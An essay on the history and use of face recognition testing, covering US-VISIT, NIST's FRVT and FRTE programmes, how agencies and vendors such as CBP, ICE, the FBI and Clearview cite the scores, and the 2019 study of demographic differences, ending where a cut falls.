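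When the new Department of Homeland Security launched US-VISIT, it took a digital photograph and two fingerprints from each visa holder who arrived at the designated airports and seaports. In *Implementation of the United States Visitor and Immigrant Status Indicator Technology Program* (2004), the department explained that it chose photographs and fingerprints because they were less intrusive than the alternatives and worked well in combination, and because police and the travel industry had long preferred them. It cited the report to Congress that contained NIST's advice, but its explanation includes no error rates and does not mention the face recognition test.

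According to another official account, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up Review of the Status of IDENT/IAFIS Integration* (2004), the Department of Homeland Security built US-VISIT on IDENT, the immigration authorities' existing fingerprint database, to get it running quickly. In July 2003 a White House committee of deputies approved two fingerprints and a photograph, the combination NIST had recommended for verification. The Inspector General criticised the department for also using this combination to search for people in the database, for which NIST had recommended ten fingerprints.

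If the department had based its decision on accuracy, it would probably have followed the advice on fingerprints too. NIST had found that an officer could take ten flat prints almost as quickly as two. Searching the FBI's criminal file with two prints cost 25 times as much as searching with ten and returned more false matches. The department kept to two prints, so it planned to check more than 99% of visitors against only a partial copy of the FBI's records.

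The existing records favoured fingerprints in any case. The FBI's criminal file held the fingerprints of more than 47 million people. The face collections that NIST had gathered for testing covered 6.1 million visa applicants and 620,000 people whom the immigration service had photographed. With these photographs, even perfect face recognition would have identified far fewer criminals.

The test therefore looks more like a supporting reason than the cause. Its figures reached Congress in a report that the law required, and the department cited that report when it set up the system. But officials would very likely have chosen fingerprints even without FRVT 2002. At most, a much better face score might have led them to use the photograph for automatic searches as well.

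US-VISIT still collected faces, storing each visitor's photograph in IDENT with the fingerprints. Officials expected the programme to cover up to 43 million visits a year. The government was therefore adding to a gallery of faces while its own measurement agency advised against searching such a gallery automatically.

### Tampa and Boston

Some police forces and airports tried face recognition without waiting for NIST. Police in Tampa, Florida, scanned the crowd at the Super Bowl in January 2001 and that summer connected face recognition to street cameras in Ybor City, a nightlife district. They stopped using it in August 2003, having made no arrests from it. Logan Airport in Boston, where two of the planes hijacked on September 11 had taken off, tried two systems at its checkpoints in 2002. Airport employees posed as wanted people. The systems missed them about four times in ten, and the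 airport installed neither system.

The Boston result is more informative than Tampa's because the testers had employees on the watchlist and could count how often the systems missed them. The airport's systems did worse than the best system in FRVT 2002, which worked from posed visa photographs and missed 23% of the people on a watchlist of 25 and 31% on a watchlist of 300. Tampa's police had no count of misses, and their street cameras operated in the conditions where FRVT 2002 found the steepest loss of accuracy.

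Both trials ended because they produced too few results. Civil liberties groups had objected loudly to the Tampa cameras, but the police said they stopped because of the lack of results. Neither trial led to a rule against trying again with better software.

### Why the warning expired

NIST at first became more critical of face recognition. In a summary of its advice written in 2004 or later, it compared the 2002 face results with the fingerprint matching that US-VISIT was using. Two fingerprints verified 99.6% of genuine claims at a false accept rate of 0.1%. The face systems had verified 90% at a false accept rate of 1%, so they rejected 25 times as many genuine claims. The original comparison had made face recognition look better against fingerprints because it used fingerprint software that was only about as good as commercial products from 1998, according to NIST's *Legacy* page. NIST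 now considered face recognition useful only for people whose fingerprints were not good enough.

But the summary compared new fingerprint results with old face results, and NIST acknowledged that it had not evaluated any advances in face recognition since 2002. There were already signs that the old figure was out of date. In February 2004, a supplement to the original report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Grother, 2004), showed that combining three of the tested systems and using several photographs of each person raised the verification rate to 99.7% at a false accept rate of 1%. This required no new algorithm, and the miss rate was a tenth of the best single system's on comparable searches.

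New algorithms later brought the gains measured in FRVT 2006, and then much larger ones. In 2002 the best system failed to rank the right person first in 27% of searches of a database of 37,437 people. The Microsoft algorithm that NIST tested in 2018 failed in 0.45% of searches of a database of 12 million. The two tests used different photographs, but no plausible difference in picture quality explains a gap that large. NIST's advice against large-scale face searches was sound when NIST gave it, but the reason for it no longer applied well before 2018.

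A warning that face recognition is inaccurate applies only until the software improves. In this case the warning may have delayed the technology's use by a few years, but anyone who wants the restraint to outlast the next generation of software needs another reason for it. Privacy was one such reason in US-VISIT. The Department of Homeland Security refused to let the FBI and other police agencies search the programme's records, in part to protect visitors' privacy, and better matching would not have resolved that objection. The objection would not necessarily have lasted longer, though, because Congress had already directed the agencies to share their data, and in 2004 the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General treated the refusal as an obstacle to remove.

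## The continuous NIST test since 2017

NIST's early tests of face recognition came years apart, so people could go on citing an error rate long after the software behind it was obsolete. In June 2017 NIST began testing verification software continuously, and two years later it was on the sixteenth edition of the resulting report (NIST, 2019). In the autumn of 2019 it also replaced its occasional tests of search software with a report that it would update as new algorithms arrived (NIST, 2019).

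### From upload to public table

To get a score, a developer first adapts its software to NIST's published C++ programming interface. The interface is a fixed set of commands, such as making a template from an image or comparing two templates, which lets NIST run every entry the same way. The developer then puts the software through a validation package, according to *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*, a guide by the trade publication Biometric Update. Finally, the developer signs a participation agreement, encrypts its files and sends NIST a download link.

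Developers submit their algorithms as compiled libraries, machine code that NIST can run without seeing the source code. Grother and colleagues call this a black-box test. It protects trade secrets, which probably makes companies more willing to enter, but it also means NIST can rarely explain why one algorithm beats another.

NIST runs the entries in the order they arrive, on images withheld from developers, and limits how long the software may take. The NIST interface document for verification allows one processor core 1.5 seconds to turn an image into a template and 0.1 milliseconds to compare two templates. At that speed, one core would need 20 minutes to compare a face with 12 million others.

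NIST then publishes the error rates under the developer's name. For search software, NIST (2021) gives separate tables for different uses and a report card for each algorithm. The verification report lists only two algorithms per developer (NIST, 2020), so older ones drop out as new ones arrive. This keeps the tables current, but a police force that bought its software five years ago may have to search old editions for the software's error rates.

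Any organisation in the world can enter for free. The main expense is paying engineers to adapt the software. According to NIST, a developer may submit to each of the main tracks once every four months. Three scores a year are enough to show whether a new design has helped, but too few for a developer to tune its software to the hidden images by trial and error.

Many kinds of organisation have entered the test. A February 2020 update added 38 search algorithms from 31 developers, 11 of them new to that track, including Imperial College London. Hyundai Motor Company submitted verification software in 2025. NIST interrupted the continuous test that August to upgrade its computers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

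In 2023 NIST divided the programme in two. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers software that works out who is in an image. Besides verification and search, it has projects on twins, face masks, video, demographic effects and travel without paper documents. The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers software that works out something else about an image. Its tracks include:

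- estimating a person's age
- judging whether a photograph is good enough to use
- detecting someone who holds up a picture or wears a mask to fool a camera
- detecting morphs, which blend two faces into one photograph so that two people can share a passport

The software tested in FATE does not identify anyone, so by itself it adds little to a government's ability to follow people. But several FATE tracks help make identification systems harder to fool.

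### Portraits and snapshots

The largest image set in the 2018 search test held 26.6 million police mugshots of 12.3 million people, taken under reasonably controlled conditions. Grother and colleagues also used 3.2 million webcam pictures from similar custody settings, 2.5 million pictures by photojournalists and amateurs, and 90,000 faces cropped from surveillance-style video. The mugshot set was almost 300 times the size of the video set, which was the closest to street surveillance. By early 2020, NIST had dropped the surveillance faces and the press photographs from its search report and was running the test on frontal mugshots, profile views and webcam pictures (NIST, 2020).

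NIST later added photographs from visa applications, border crossings and self-service kiosks. In a related study of passengers leaving the country, it ran recent algorithms on real entry and exit photographs supplied by offices of the Department of Homeland Security. The study simulated a process in which a match would let a passenger board without showing a boarding pass and would record the departure for passport control. This was still a technology test, but its images came from the kind of place where the government planned to use the software.

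NIST scores search software in investigation mode, where the software returns a list of candidates, and in identification mode, where it returns alerts above a threshold. Grother's slides call identification mode "lights out" because the system reaches a conclusion without a person looking through a list.

The identification mode covers two different situations. A licensing office that looks for banned drivers applying under a new name expects most applicants to be absent from its gallery, while a cruise ship that admits passengers by face expects nearly everyone to be in its gallery. An error at the licensing office might bring an honest applicant under suspicion, and an error on the ship could let a stranger aboard.

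### The gain from 2013 to 2018

The twentyfold fall in misses between 2013 and 2018 is the best-known result of the NIST programme. To measure it, Grother and colleagues exactly repeated a test they had run on algorithms from October 2013 and reported in April 2014, with a gallery of 1.6 million people. The best algorithms in each year had these miss rates (FNIR):

| What counts as a miss | October 2013 | June 2018 | Improvement |
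|---|---|---|---|
| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% | 19-fold |
| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% | 18-fold |
| Right person not found at an FPIR of 0.1% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 6-fold |

The twentyfold gain applies to investigations, and the gain for alerts was only sixfold. A detective with one photograph from a crime scene benefited more from the new software than a police force that wanted to scan crowds.

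At least 28 developers had algorithms that outperformed the best one from 2013. But error rates on the same task still ranged from a few tenths of one percent to more than 50%, depending mainly on who had written the software.

The 2018 test also measured the value of keeping old photographs. The Microsoft algorithm's miss rate was 0.45% when the gallery held one recent picture of each of 12 million people, and 0.19% when it also held all their earlier pictures. Clerical errors in the records caused some of this difference. After correction for those errors, adding the earlier pictures lowered the miss rate from 0.27% to 0.19%. An agency that keeps every photograph can therefore search somewhat more accurately with the same software.

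### Deep learning or the test?

Grother and colleagues attribute the gain to deep neural networks, and its timing strongly supports this view. NIST also tested search software in 2010 and 2013. Between those tests, the leading company, NEC of Japan, cut its misses by only about 30%, and other active developers cut theirs by about 10%. A free public test on hidden images had been available for years, but rapid progress began only after developers adopted a method from elsewhere.

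The test may still have influenced what developers did with the new method. Academic researchers had mostly worked on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark in which algorithms judge whether two photographs show the same person and a very high rate of false matches is allowed. A later benchmark, MegaFace, used larger galleries but mainly measured how often the right person ranked first. Neither gave developers much reason to keep strangers' match scores below a strict threshold. NIST started the 2018 test partly to measure this ability, which matters for background checks and intelligence searches in galleries of up to 100 million people.

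NIST also gave developers technical feedback between rounds. In the June 2018 results, the software found the right person for at least 10% of images but with a score too weak to tell from a false match. For algorithms submitted that October, the figure was at least 5%. The feedback may have helped, but NIST records that nine developers joined and seven left between the two rounds, and neural networks were improving quickly everywhere. Nobody ran a comparison in which some developers got no feedback.

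Deep learning seems to account for most of the gain. The test most likely contributed by directing some of the effort towards large galleries and strict thresholds, which watchlists and border systems need and academic benchmarks had neglected. Grother and colleagues write that NIST's evaluations "have fostered improvements in the state of the art", but don't estimate how much.

### Results up to 2026

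After 2018, algorithms had little room to improve in investigation mode, at least with good mugshots, but much more at strict thresholds. At an FPIR of 0.1%, the best algorithm in 2018 missed 10.7% of the people it should have found in a gallery of 12 million. In July 2024 NEC's software missed 0.15% at the same FPIR, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). Even with a smaller gallery of 1.6 million, the best miss rate in 2018 was about ten times as high as NEC's.

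NIST's current ranking table uses a looser FPIR of 0.3%, as Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N* explains. In February 2023 the French company Idemia led on the 12 million mugshots. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, its software matched 99.88% of searches, a miss rate of 0.12%.

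Better software may not account for all of the fall since 2018. Grother's slides on the gallery of 12 million mugshots show that some people are in the records under two identities. If one of those identities is in the gallery and a tester searches for the other, a correct match counts as a false alarm. To keep the FPIR at 0.1%, the tester must then raise the threshold above the scores of these mislabelled pairs, which makes the software miss more genuine matches. NIST has since removed some mislabelled images, which would lower the miss rate without any change to an algorithm.

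By 2026 the leading companies were close in accuracy. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported on 10 August that the gaps were narrowing and that vendors were competing on larger galleries, profile matching and performance in real use. Three days later IDEMIA Public Security announced that it had come first in every mugshot category, including the search of 12 million people. It also claimed to have cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. Its announcement gives no miss rate for either task.

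When error rates are this low, a few photographs can decide the ranking. In a trial as large as the main one in 2020, a lead of 0.01 percentage points amounts to about 15 searches, some of which might involve a wrong label or an identical twin. Buyers would learn more from the error rates than from the ranks, and more still from a trial on their own photographs.

The narrowing also means that more suppliers are gaining the ability to search a national gallery. In September 2026 TrueSight Laboratories, an American developer that the trade press called a mystery, came near the top of the search table soon after a strong debut in verification, according to Singal's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (2026). Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that verification also had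 new leaders that month, while differences between demographic groups persisted.

Algorithms still differ in how well they handle difficult pictures. In the 2026 edition of the demonstration with his 2004 portrait, Grother included some pictures that remained hard for all ten algorithms he used. With one picture, the portrait did not appear in the top 50 results. With another, only one algorithm, a Chinese one, found the portrait, and it ranked it 15th. With a third, the portrait came first but with a weak score. The demonstration uses one man's face, so it can't give an error rate, but it suggests that the remaining failures come from unusually poor images.

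ROC, a Denver company formerly called Rank One Computing, similarly argued at a NIST conference that some of NIST's benchmarks were becoming saturated and that nobody knew what kinds of error remained in them (ROC, 2024). Matching a profile view to a frontal mugshot had more room for improvement. Several algorithms ranked the right person first in about 95% of these searches, against a gallery of 1.6 million.

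### A minimum score for entry

On 15 October 2026, Singal reported in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* that new entrants to the search test must first reach a minimum accuracy in verification. Since 2019, NIST had already required developers to demonstrate high accuracy in verification before entering the search track.

A minimum accuracy requirement saves NIST from running searches of millions of faces with software that can't reliably compare two. It also means that every newcomer in the search table will now have passed a government accuracy check. A vendor could advertise that fact whatever its rank, even though NIST insists that its test is not a certification.

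The rule makes the test less useful as a warning. In 2018 the weakest search results were evidence that some products were unfit for use. Similarly weak newcomers will now be missing from the search table. Their verification scores should still be public, but a buyer would have to know to look there.

### The people in the photographs

A test this large needs photographs of millions of people, most of whom never agreed to take part. The academics Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont objected in Slate in March 2019 that the images include people under arrest, applicants for US visas and children photographed by their abusers. None of these people had consented to help improve face recognition, and few could have refused the original photograph.

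NIST documents confirm that it used pictures of exploited children. In 2016 it organised a separate evaluation called CHEXIA-FACE. The test plan limits the evaluation to imagery relevant to child exploitation and offers developers help in improving their accuracy. One task was to group images by person without knowing how many people there were. An investigator would need to do the same to count the victims in images on a seized hard drive.

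These images later became part of the regular test. In September 2019 the verification results included a category called "ChildExp" alongside visa photographs and mugshots, and the company EverAI, now Paravision, ranked first in it, according to Biometric Update's *Yitu and VisionLabs impress in latest NIST facial recognition test results*. Identifying abused children is among the strongest reasons to build face recognition, but a company could also use a high rank in this category to promote software it sold for other purposes.

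In response to the article, NIST said that other agencies had collected the photographs during their own work, and that it followed the rules on human subjects when using them. It added that the Department of Homeland Security kept the images of exploited children and never sent them to NIST. NIST's office for research protections had reviewed the search test and classified it as "not human subjects research".

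That ruling settles whether federal research rules required NIST to ask for consent, but it doesn't answer the objection that an arrested person or a visa applicant should have some say in whether the state uses their face to improve a tool for identifying people like them. FERET's organisers got consent, but from only 1,199 people. No organiser could recruit 12 million volunteers, so requiring consent would probably have ended the tests with very large galleries. NIST would then know much less about how often a national system picks out the wrong person.

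NIST keeps the test images secret, whereas thousands of researchers have downloaded public collections of faces from the web. The secrecy gives the people in the images some protection by reducing the risk of a leak, but it doesn't help those who object to the purpose of the test.

### Outside the test

NIST scores the software library that a developer submits, which may differ from what customers use. The participation agreement doesn't require an entry to be a commercial product, and many entries are prototypes. Cloud services are a particular problem because the supplier runs them on its own servers and can change them at any time. NIST could test a compiled version of the matching software, but not the service that police use over the internet.

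Entry is also voluntary. In 2018, a number of companies that claimed to offer face recognition did not enter, nor did most universities working on it. More than 100 developers had entered search algorithms by early 2023, but a company with weak software has little reason to submit it, so the published results may well make the industry as a whole look better than it is.

Even when a developer enters, NIST's test may leave out much of what makes its product powerful. Clearview AI, which sells police forces searches of photographs collected from the web, was among the entrants in the July 2024 search results, according to Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition evaluations showcase accuracy gains, new developers*. NIST ran the company's algorithm on government photographs. The score is a fair measure of the algorithm, but it doesn't measure how many people Clearview can find, which depends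 on whose photographs it has collected.

In 2024 NIST opened a new Face in Video Evaluation, separate from the regular search rankings, to test video, the material closest to live surveillance. ROC asked NIST to include video in the continuous benchmark, which it said would be "critically impactful". ROC was probably right about the effect on developers, who would then be scored regularly on footage of people who aren't posing and would try to improve. Whether that would be good depends on whether one wants this kind of surveillance to work better.

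Operators can also use an algorithm on images unlike those in the test. Grother's slides describe a "capture envelope", the range of pose, light, sharpness and other conditions within which face recognition should work. Outside it, software can produce more false matches as well as miss more people. In one of Grother's examples, a comparison with a picture of only 32 by 24 pixels produced a high score for two different people. With one algorithm, false matches also rose as faces turned away from the camera. A police force that sets its threshold from results on mugshots could therefore get more false alerts than it expects when it searches with tiny or turned faces from a street camera.

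NIST chooses the gallery for its tests, whereas a police force compiles its own watchlist, which may include ten-year-old custody pictures or snapshots from social media. Only an operational test can measure how well the software works with such a list and how officers respond to its alerts.

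## How buyers and vendors use the scores

A government agency choosing face recognition software has few independent results to go on apart from NIST's. According to Biometric Update's *NIST nominee pressed on AI standards, facial recognition oversight*, agencies across the federal government rely on NIST's test when they evaluate systems for investigations and security. Some agencies pick software from the results table, while others cite the table to defend software they already have.

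### The FBI's new search algorithm

The FBI keeps a national collection of mugshots that police can search with a photograph of an unknown person. A search returns between 2 and 50 candidates, and FBI policy forbids officers from treating any of them as a positive identification. The FBI originally required the software to find the right person, if present, at least 85% of the time, and in the FBI's own tests it did so 86% of the time.

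Goodwin (2019) criticised the FBI's tests of its face recognition system in *Face Recognition Technology*, written for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The FBI had tested only the longest list, of 50 candidates, and had used a database of 926,000 photographs when the real one held about 30 million. It had never measured false positives. The Justice Department replied that the system could not produce any because it supplied leads, not identifications, but by NIST's definition its false positive rate was 100%.

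In June 2019 Kimberly J. Del Greco, an FBI official, told the same House committee how the bureau was replacing this software. She described NIST's 2018 test of 127 algorithms and said, "From this test, the FBI determined a best-fit solution" (*Statement of Kimberly J. Del Greco*, 2019). The chosen algorithm ranked the right person first in 99.12% of searches and in the top 50 in 99.72%. The miss rate on a list of 50 would therefore fall from 14% to 0.28%, although the two figures come from different photographs and galleries.

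Del Greco did not name the vendor, but its algorithm probably did not have the best score. It failed to rank the right person first in 0.88% of searches, compared with 0.45% for Microsoft's algorithm in NIST's mugshot trial with 12 million people. If the FBI's figure also comes from the mugshot trials, the bureau passed over at least one more accurate product. Del Greco called the winner the "best cost solution within the current FBI contract", which suggests that the FBI used the test to make a shortlist and then chose from it based on price and convenience.

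Police forces that used the system would get the better software once the FBI installed it, without having to make a new decision. By May 2019, 14 states were connected to the system, and the FBI had received 152,565 search requests in just over two and a half years.

When the GAO asked the FBI to review its live system's accuracy every year, the FBI said that annual testing with NIST would meet the request. Goodwin disagreed because NIST would not be testing in an operational environment. The FBI also did not apply the same care to everything it searched. One of its units could search, or ask others to search, more than 641 million photographs, many of them held by states and other federal agencies with their own software. The Justice Department declined to assess that software and saw value in searching every available database, regardless of its accuracy.

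### NEC at the border

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) compares travellers with small galleries of passport and visa photographs, such as those of the people expected on a particular flight. In February 2020 a House committee questioned the agency about NIST's new findings on race, sex and age. Wagner (*Testimony of John P. Wagner*, 2020) answered for CBP that it used only one of the 189 algorithms in the NIST report. That algorithm came from the Japanese company NEC, which had "ranked first or second in most categories evaluated".

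CBP was defending its system by citing the rank of an NEC algorithm it was not yet using. Under questioning, Wagner said that the agency was running an earlier version and planned to switch to the tested one the following month. Nextgov's *CBP Is Upgrading to a New Facial Recognition Algorithm in March* (2020) adds that land crossings used a separate NEC algorithm for verification, which NIST had not tested. According to HSToday, Charles Romine, who directed the responsible NIST laboratory, told the committee that NIST had no independent way to check whether the software in the field was the software it had tested.

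By CBP's own figures, its system matched 97 to 98% of travellers, and Wagner blamed the failures on cameras, lighting, behaviour and old photographs. Travellers the software failed to match showed their passports to a person instead. CBP had also agreed to give NIST its operational data so that NIST could advise on algorithms, thresholds and the make-up of galleries, which was a better use of NIST's skills than quoting a rank. GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020) reports that the system was at 27 US airports by May 2020.

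NEC's score helped CBP defend the programme in Congress, and the agency planned to install the tested version soon after the results came out. Wagner's testimony doesn't show, however, that CBP originally chose NEC for its score.

When the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent, renewed its NEC software in 2024, the difficulty of switching was a stronger reason to stay than a ranking. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists a three-year maintenance contract worth up to $23.85 million, with a single bidder. According to Biometric Update's *DHS to award sole source contract for NEC face biometrics software licenses*, DHS said a new supplier would need 6 to 12 months to reprocess the more than 1.2 billion face images that NEC's software had turned into templates. DHS also argued that nobody could know whether another product would do as well without extensive tests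 on the department's own data, so by its reasoning NIST's table is not enough to choose a replacement.

According to DHS, one user of the system would need 13 times the staff if face matching became 1.84% less accurate. That figure makes sense if people currently handle about 0.15% of cases and the software clears the rest, because another 1.84 percentage points would raise their share to roughly 2%. For an agency on this scale, a seemingly trivial lead in NIST's table can therefore save a lot of labour.

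Some officials want to require a score for public funding, as Virginia law does for police. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) recommends that federal grantees show verified results from NIST or a similar government-backed test, including results across demographic groups. The commission was most concerned about public housing agencies, which had bought face recognition with federal money but without federal oversight of its use. It also noted that NIST's results come from a laboratory and asked Congress to have NIST design a test for systems in actual use.

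### Rankings as advertising

A vendor can nearly always find a table in which it does well. In September 2025 ROC announced that it was the "#1 Western vendor" in investigative search on photographs from immigration lanes and traveller kiosks. Its charts compare it only with other Western companies. ROC also gave its world rank for verification on border photographs, which was third, but it gave none for investigative search, so a reader can't tell how many Asian developers did better there.

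The word "Western" is also a sales argument. ROC describes its software as American-made and offers it to "U.S. agencies and allies", some of whom would hesitate to buy from China however good the score. Biometric Update's *IDEMIA’s latest facial recognition algorithm with strong NIST test results now available* reports that Idemia made a similarly limited comparison in March 2019, claiming to have beaten the US government's other suppliers by 30%. This left out every company that did not supply the US government.

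Speed is another selling point. ROC advertised that its software could search 12 million records in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware. At that rate, one machine could search a national gallery of that size almost 60,000 times a day. A passport office could use this speed to save money, while a police force could use it to identify a whole crowd.

Some vendor claims go beyond what a score can support. In its August 2026 announcement, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) cited a "top tier" result for fairness in false positives and told users they could be confident of complying with "the most demanding AI regulations in the world". But a buyer's compliance also depends on what it uses the software for, whose faces it stores and who checks the results. The company also wrote that the benchmark measures performance in "real-world scenarios", although NIST runs the software on stored images.

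It is hard to trace a sale to a particular ranking. A year after announcing its scores, ROC won a Justice Department contract that could exceed $64 million, according to Burt (2026) in *Second US federal biometrics contract win of 2026 for ROC*. The department wanted face recognition and other video analysis to handle digital evidence in federal criminal investigations. ROC's good scores presumably didn't hurt its bid, but the scores it had announced were for still photographs, many of them taken at borders, and the department was buying tools for video.

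### Selling without a score

Amazon, which sold police a face recognition service called Rekognition, was not among the 99 developers in NIST's 2019 report on demographic differences. Participation in the test is voluntary. A police force could have refused to buy any system without a NIST result, but federal law did not require it to. The Commission on Civil Rights found in 2024 that no federal law expressly authorised or limited the government's use of face recognition.

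The lack of a NIST score did not stop federal agencies from using Clearview AI, which searches photographs from the web. The GAO surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers and found that 20 owned or used face recognition. Defense One's *20 Federal Agencies Used Face-Recognition Tech in 2019-20* (2021) lists Clearview among the outside systems that those agencies reported. Federal officers were therefore using it by the middle of 2020 at the latest, more than a year before Clearview first entered NIST's test in the autumn of 2021.

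Some agencies did not know which face recognition systems their staff were using, so they could not check those systems' scores. The GAO told 13 of them to start tracking the outside systems that employees searched and to assess the risks.

Once Clearview had a test result, it could answer people who doubted that its software worked. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology* quotes a September 2025 contract with the investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) that describes the product as "independently tested facial image search technology". The tester was presumably NIST. The same sentence of the contract describes a database of more than 50 billion faces as the largest available, and that database looks like the real reason for the purchase.

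CBP also bought 15 Clearview licences for one year, for $225,000. *CBP Signs $225,000 Sole-Source Deal With Clearview AI for Facial Recognition* puts the company's database at over 60 billion images by then. CBP said it held no competition because only Clearview could meet its needs. More than 100 developers have entered search algorithms in NIST's test, so an agency that mainly wanted accurate matching would have had plenty of choice. The Bureau of Indian Affairs also planned to buy six Clearview accounts without competition, for missing-person cases. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, reports that the bureau's records show Clearview was already running there months before the procurement notice appeared.

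Clearview's database holds more than 2,000 times as many images as the largest set in NIST's 2018 search test, and web photographs are more varied than mugshots. The software could therefore make many more errors in use than its score suggests. Most of the company's critics object to its having collected the photographs, and a good score has no bearing on whether it should have.

### Mobile Fortify

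In 2020 Wagner told Congress that CBP's face checks at the border were "not a surveillance program". He said CBP used no hidden cameras and compared faces only where an identity check already existed. In 2025 ICE officers began using CBP's matching systems on the street through a phone app called Mobile Fortify.

An officer points the phone at someone's face or fingertips, and the app sends the images to CBP. CBP's software compares them with government records and returns possible matches with names and other personal details. ICE's version became operational on 20 May 2025, according to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*. In an email quoted by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025), ICE told its deportation officers to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know". This use is identification, whereas most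 of CBP's earlier work confirmed that travellers were who they claimed to be.

The supplier is again NEC. ICE has no contract with the company and uses its software through CBP, an arrangement that became public only with the DHS inventory, as Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reports. ICE thus got software from one of the top-ranked suppliers in NIST's table without ever holding a competition for face recognition or having to compare scores.

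WIRED's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are* reports an estimate that ICE had used its face-recognition app more than 100,000 times, on citizens as well as immigrants. Agents have also used the app on protesters, and the databases behind it hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). User manuals described in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* show that the app also links records from the State Department, the FBI and individual states.

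Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told him that an apparent match in the Mobile Fortify app is a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that officers may then ignore evidence of citizenship, even a birth certificate. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, called this practice, if true, "jaw-droppingly irresponsible". EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) says the civil liberties groups that signed it knew of no other American law enforcement agency whose policy treats a face match as definitive. It adds that even CBP, which developed the app, does not consider a match definitive.

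During one immigration raid, the app returned two different names for the same detained woman, both of them wrong, according to a CBP official's testimony reported in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. An error rate can't be calculated from one case, and DHS had apparently not finished working one out. Its inventory lists ICE's use of the app as deployed and "high-impact", but gives the status of pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment, the independent review and an appeal process as "in-progress". ICE states in its entry that it did not test or evaluate the underlying models itself, and refers readers to CBP's entry.

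No published NIST result seems to cover identifying people on the street with an officer's phone. NEC's software has done extremely well on posed mugshots with a gallery of 12 million people, but an officer's phone may catch a frightened person in bad light with their head turned. The databases also hold about 100 times as many images as that gallery had people. Border photographs are probably the closest match in NIST's collection, and even these "present challenges for face recognition", according to a 2025 NIST study quoted by Stanley. WIRED investigated the app and concluded that its design does not allow reliable identification on the street.

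A larger gallery alone can produce many more false matches. Suppose that software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. At a departure gate with 300 passengers in the gallery, it would wrongly match about one in 3,300 people who aren't in the gallery. A search of all 1.2 billion images at the same threshold would return about 1,200 strangers. DHS could set a much stricter threshold, which would miss more true matches, or the app could show only the most similar face, which will belong to a stranger whenever the person being scanned isn't in the database. Neither choice would justify calling a match definitive.

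Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported in June that ICE intended to give its face recognition app for checking immigration status to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reported that some local police already had access that month. Like ICE, these agencies would get face recognition without buying it, so they would have no tender in which to ask for a score.

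## The 2019 report on race, sex and age

A face recognition system that makes few false matches overall can still make many more for some groups than for others. The clearest example of a NIST test serving as a warning is its December 2019 study of how much error rates differ by race, sex, age and country of birth.

### Gender Shades

Much of the public concern came from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which studied a different technology. It tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses whether a face is male or female. The test used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist graded each person's skin tone on a six-point scale. The programs' error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

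The programs' overall accuracy, between 88% and 94%, hid this gap. Poor photographs from some parliaments might have caused the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, which had consistent pictures of people with many skin tones, and found that the gap remained. They also found that only 4.4% of the people in the first Janus benchmark were darker-skinned women, so software could do badly on them and still get a good average score.

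A sex classifier assigns one of two labels to a single face, while face recognition software compares two faces, so errors in one task don't establish errors in the other. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that people widely cited studies of sex classifiers against face recognition software the studies had not tested. But they accepted the criticism of the classifiers and set out to measure similar effects in face recognition. NIST's regular verification reports had shown large differences by sex, age and race since 2017. The new study used more photographs and also tested searches.

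### How NIST measured the differences

NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots, visa and immigration application photos, and pictures taken at border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the rest, NIST used country of birth and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable stand-in for race.

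Most operators use one threshold for everybody, so NIST did too. For the mugshots, it set each algorithm's threshold so that one in 10,000 comparisons between two different white men produced a match, then counted wrong matches in the other groups at that same threshold. The share of comparisons between different people that produce a match is the false match rate, which earlier tests called the false accept rate. Many academic studies instead compare groups' misses at equal false match rates, which hides any difference in false matches.

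NIST also compared strangers of the same sex, age group and country of birth, because an impostor would choose the passport of someone similar. Within each country, such pairs produced more than ten times as many false matches as random pairs. A test that mostly compares people who differ in sex, age and country of birth will make software look safer than it is.

### False matches

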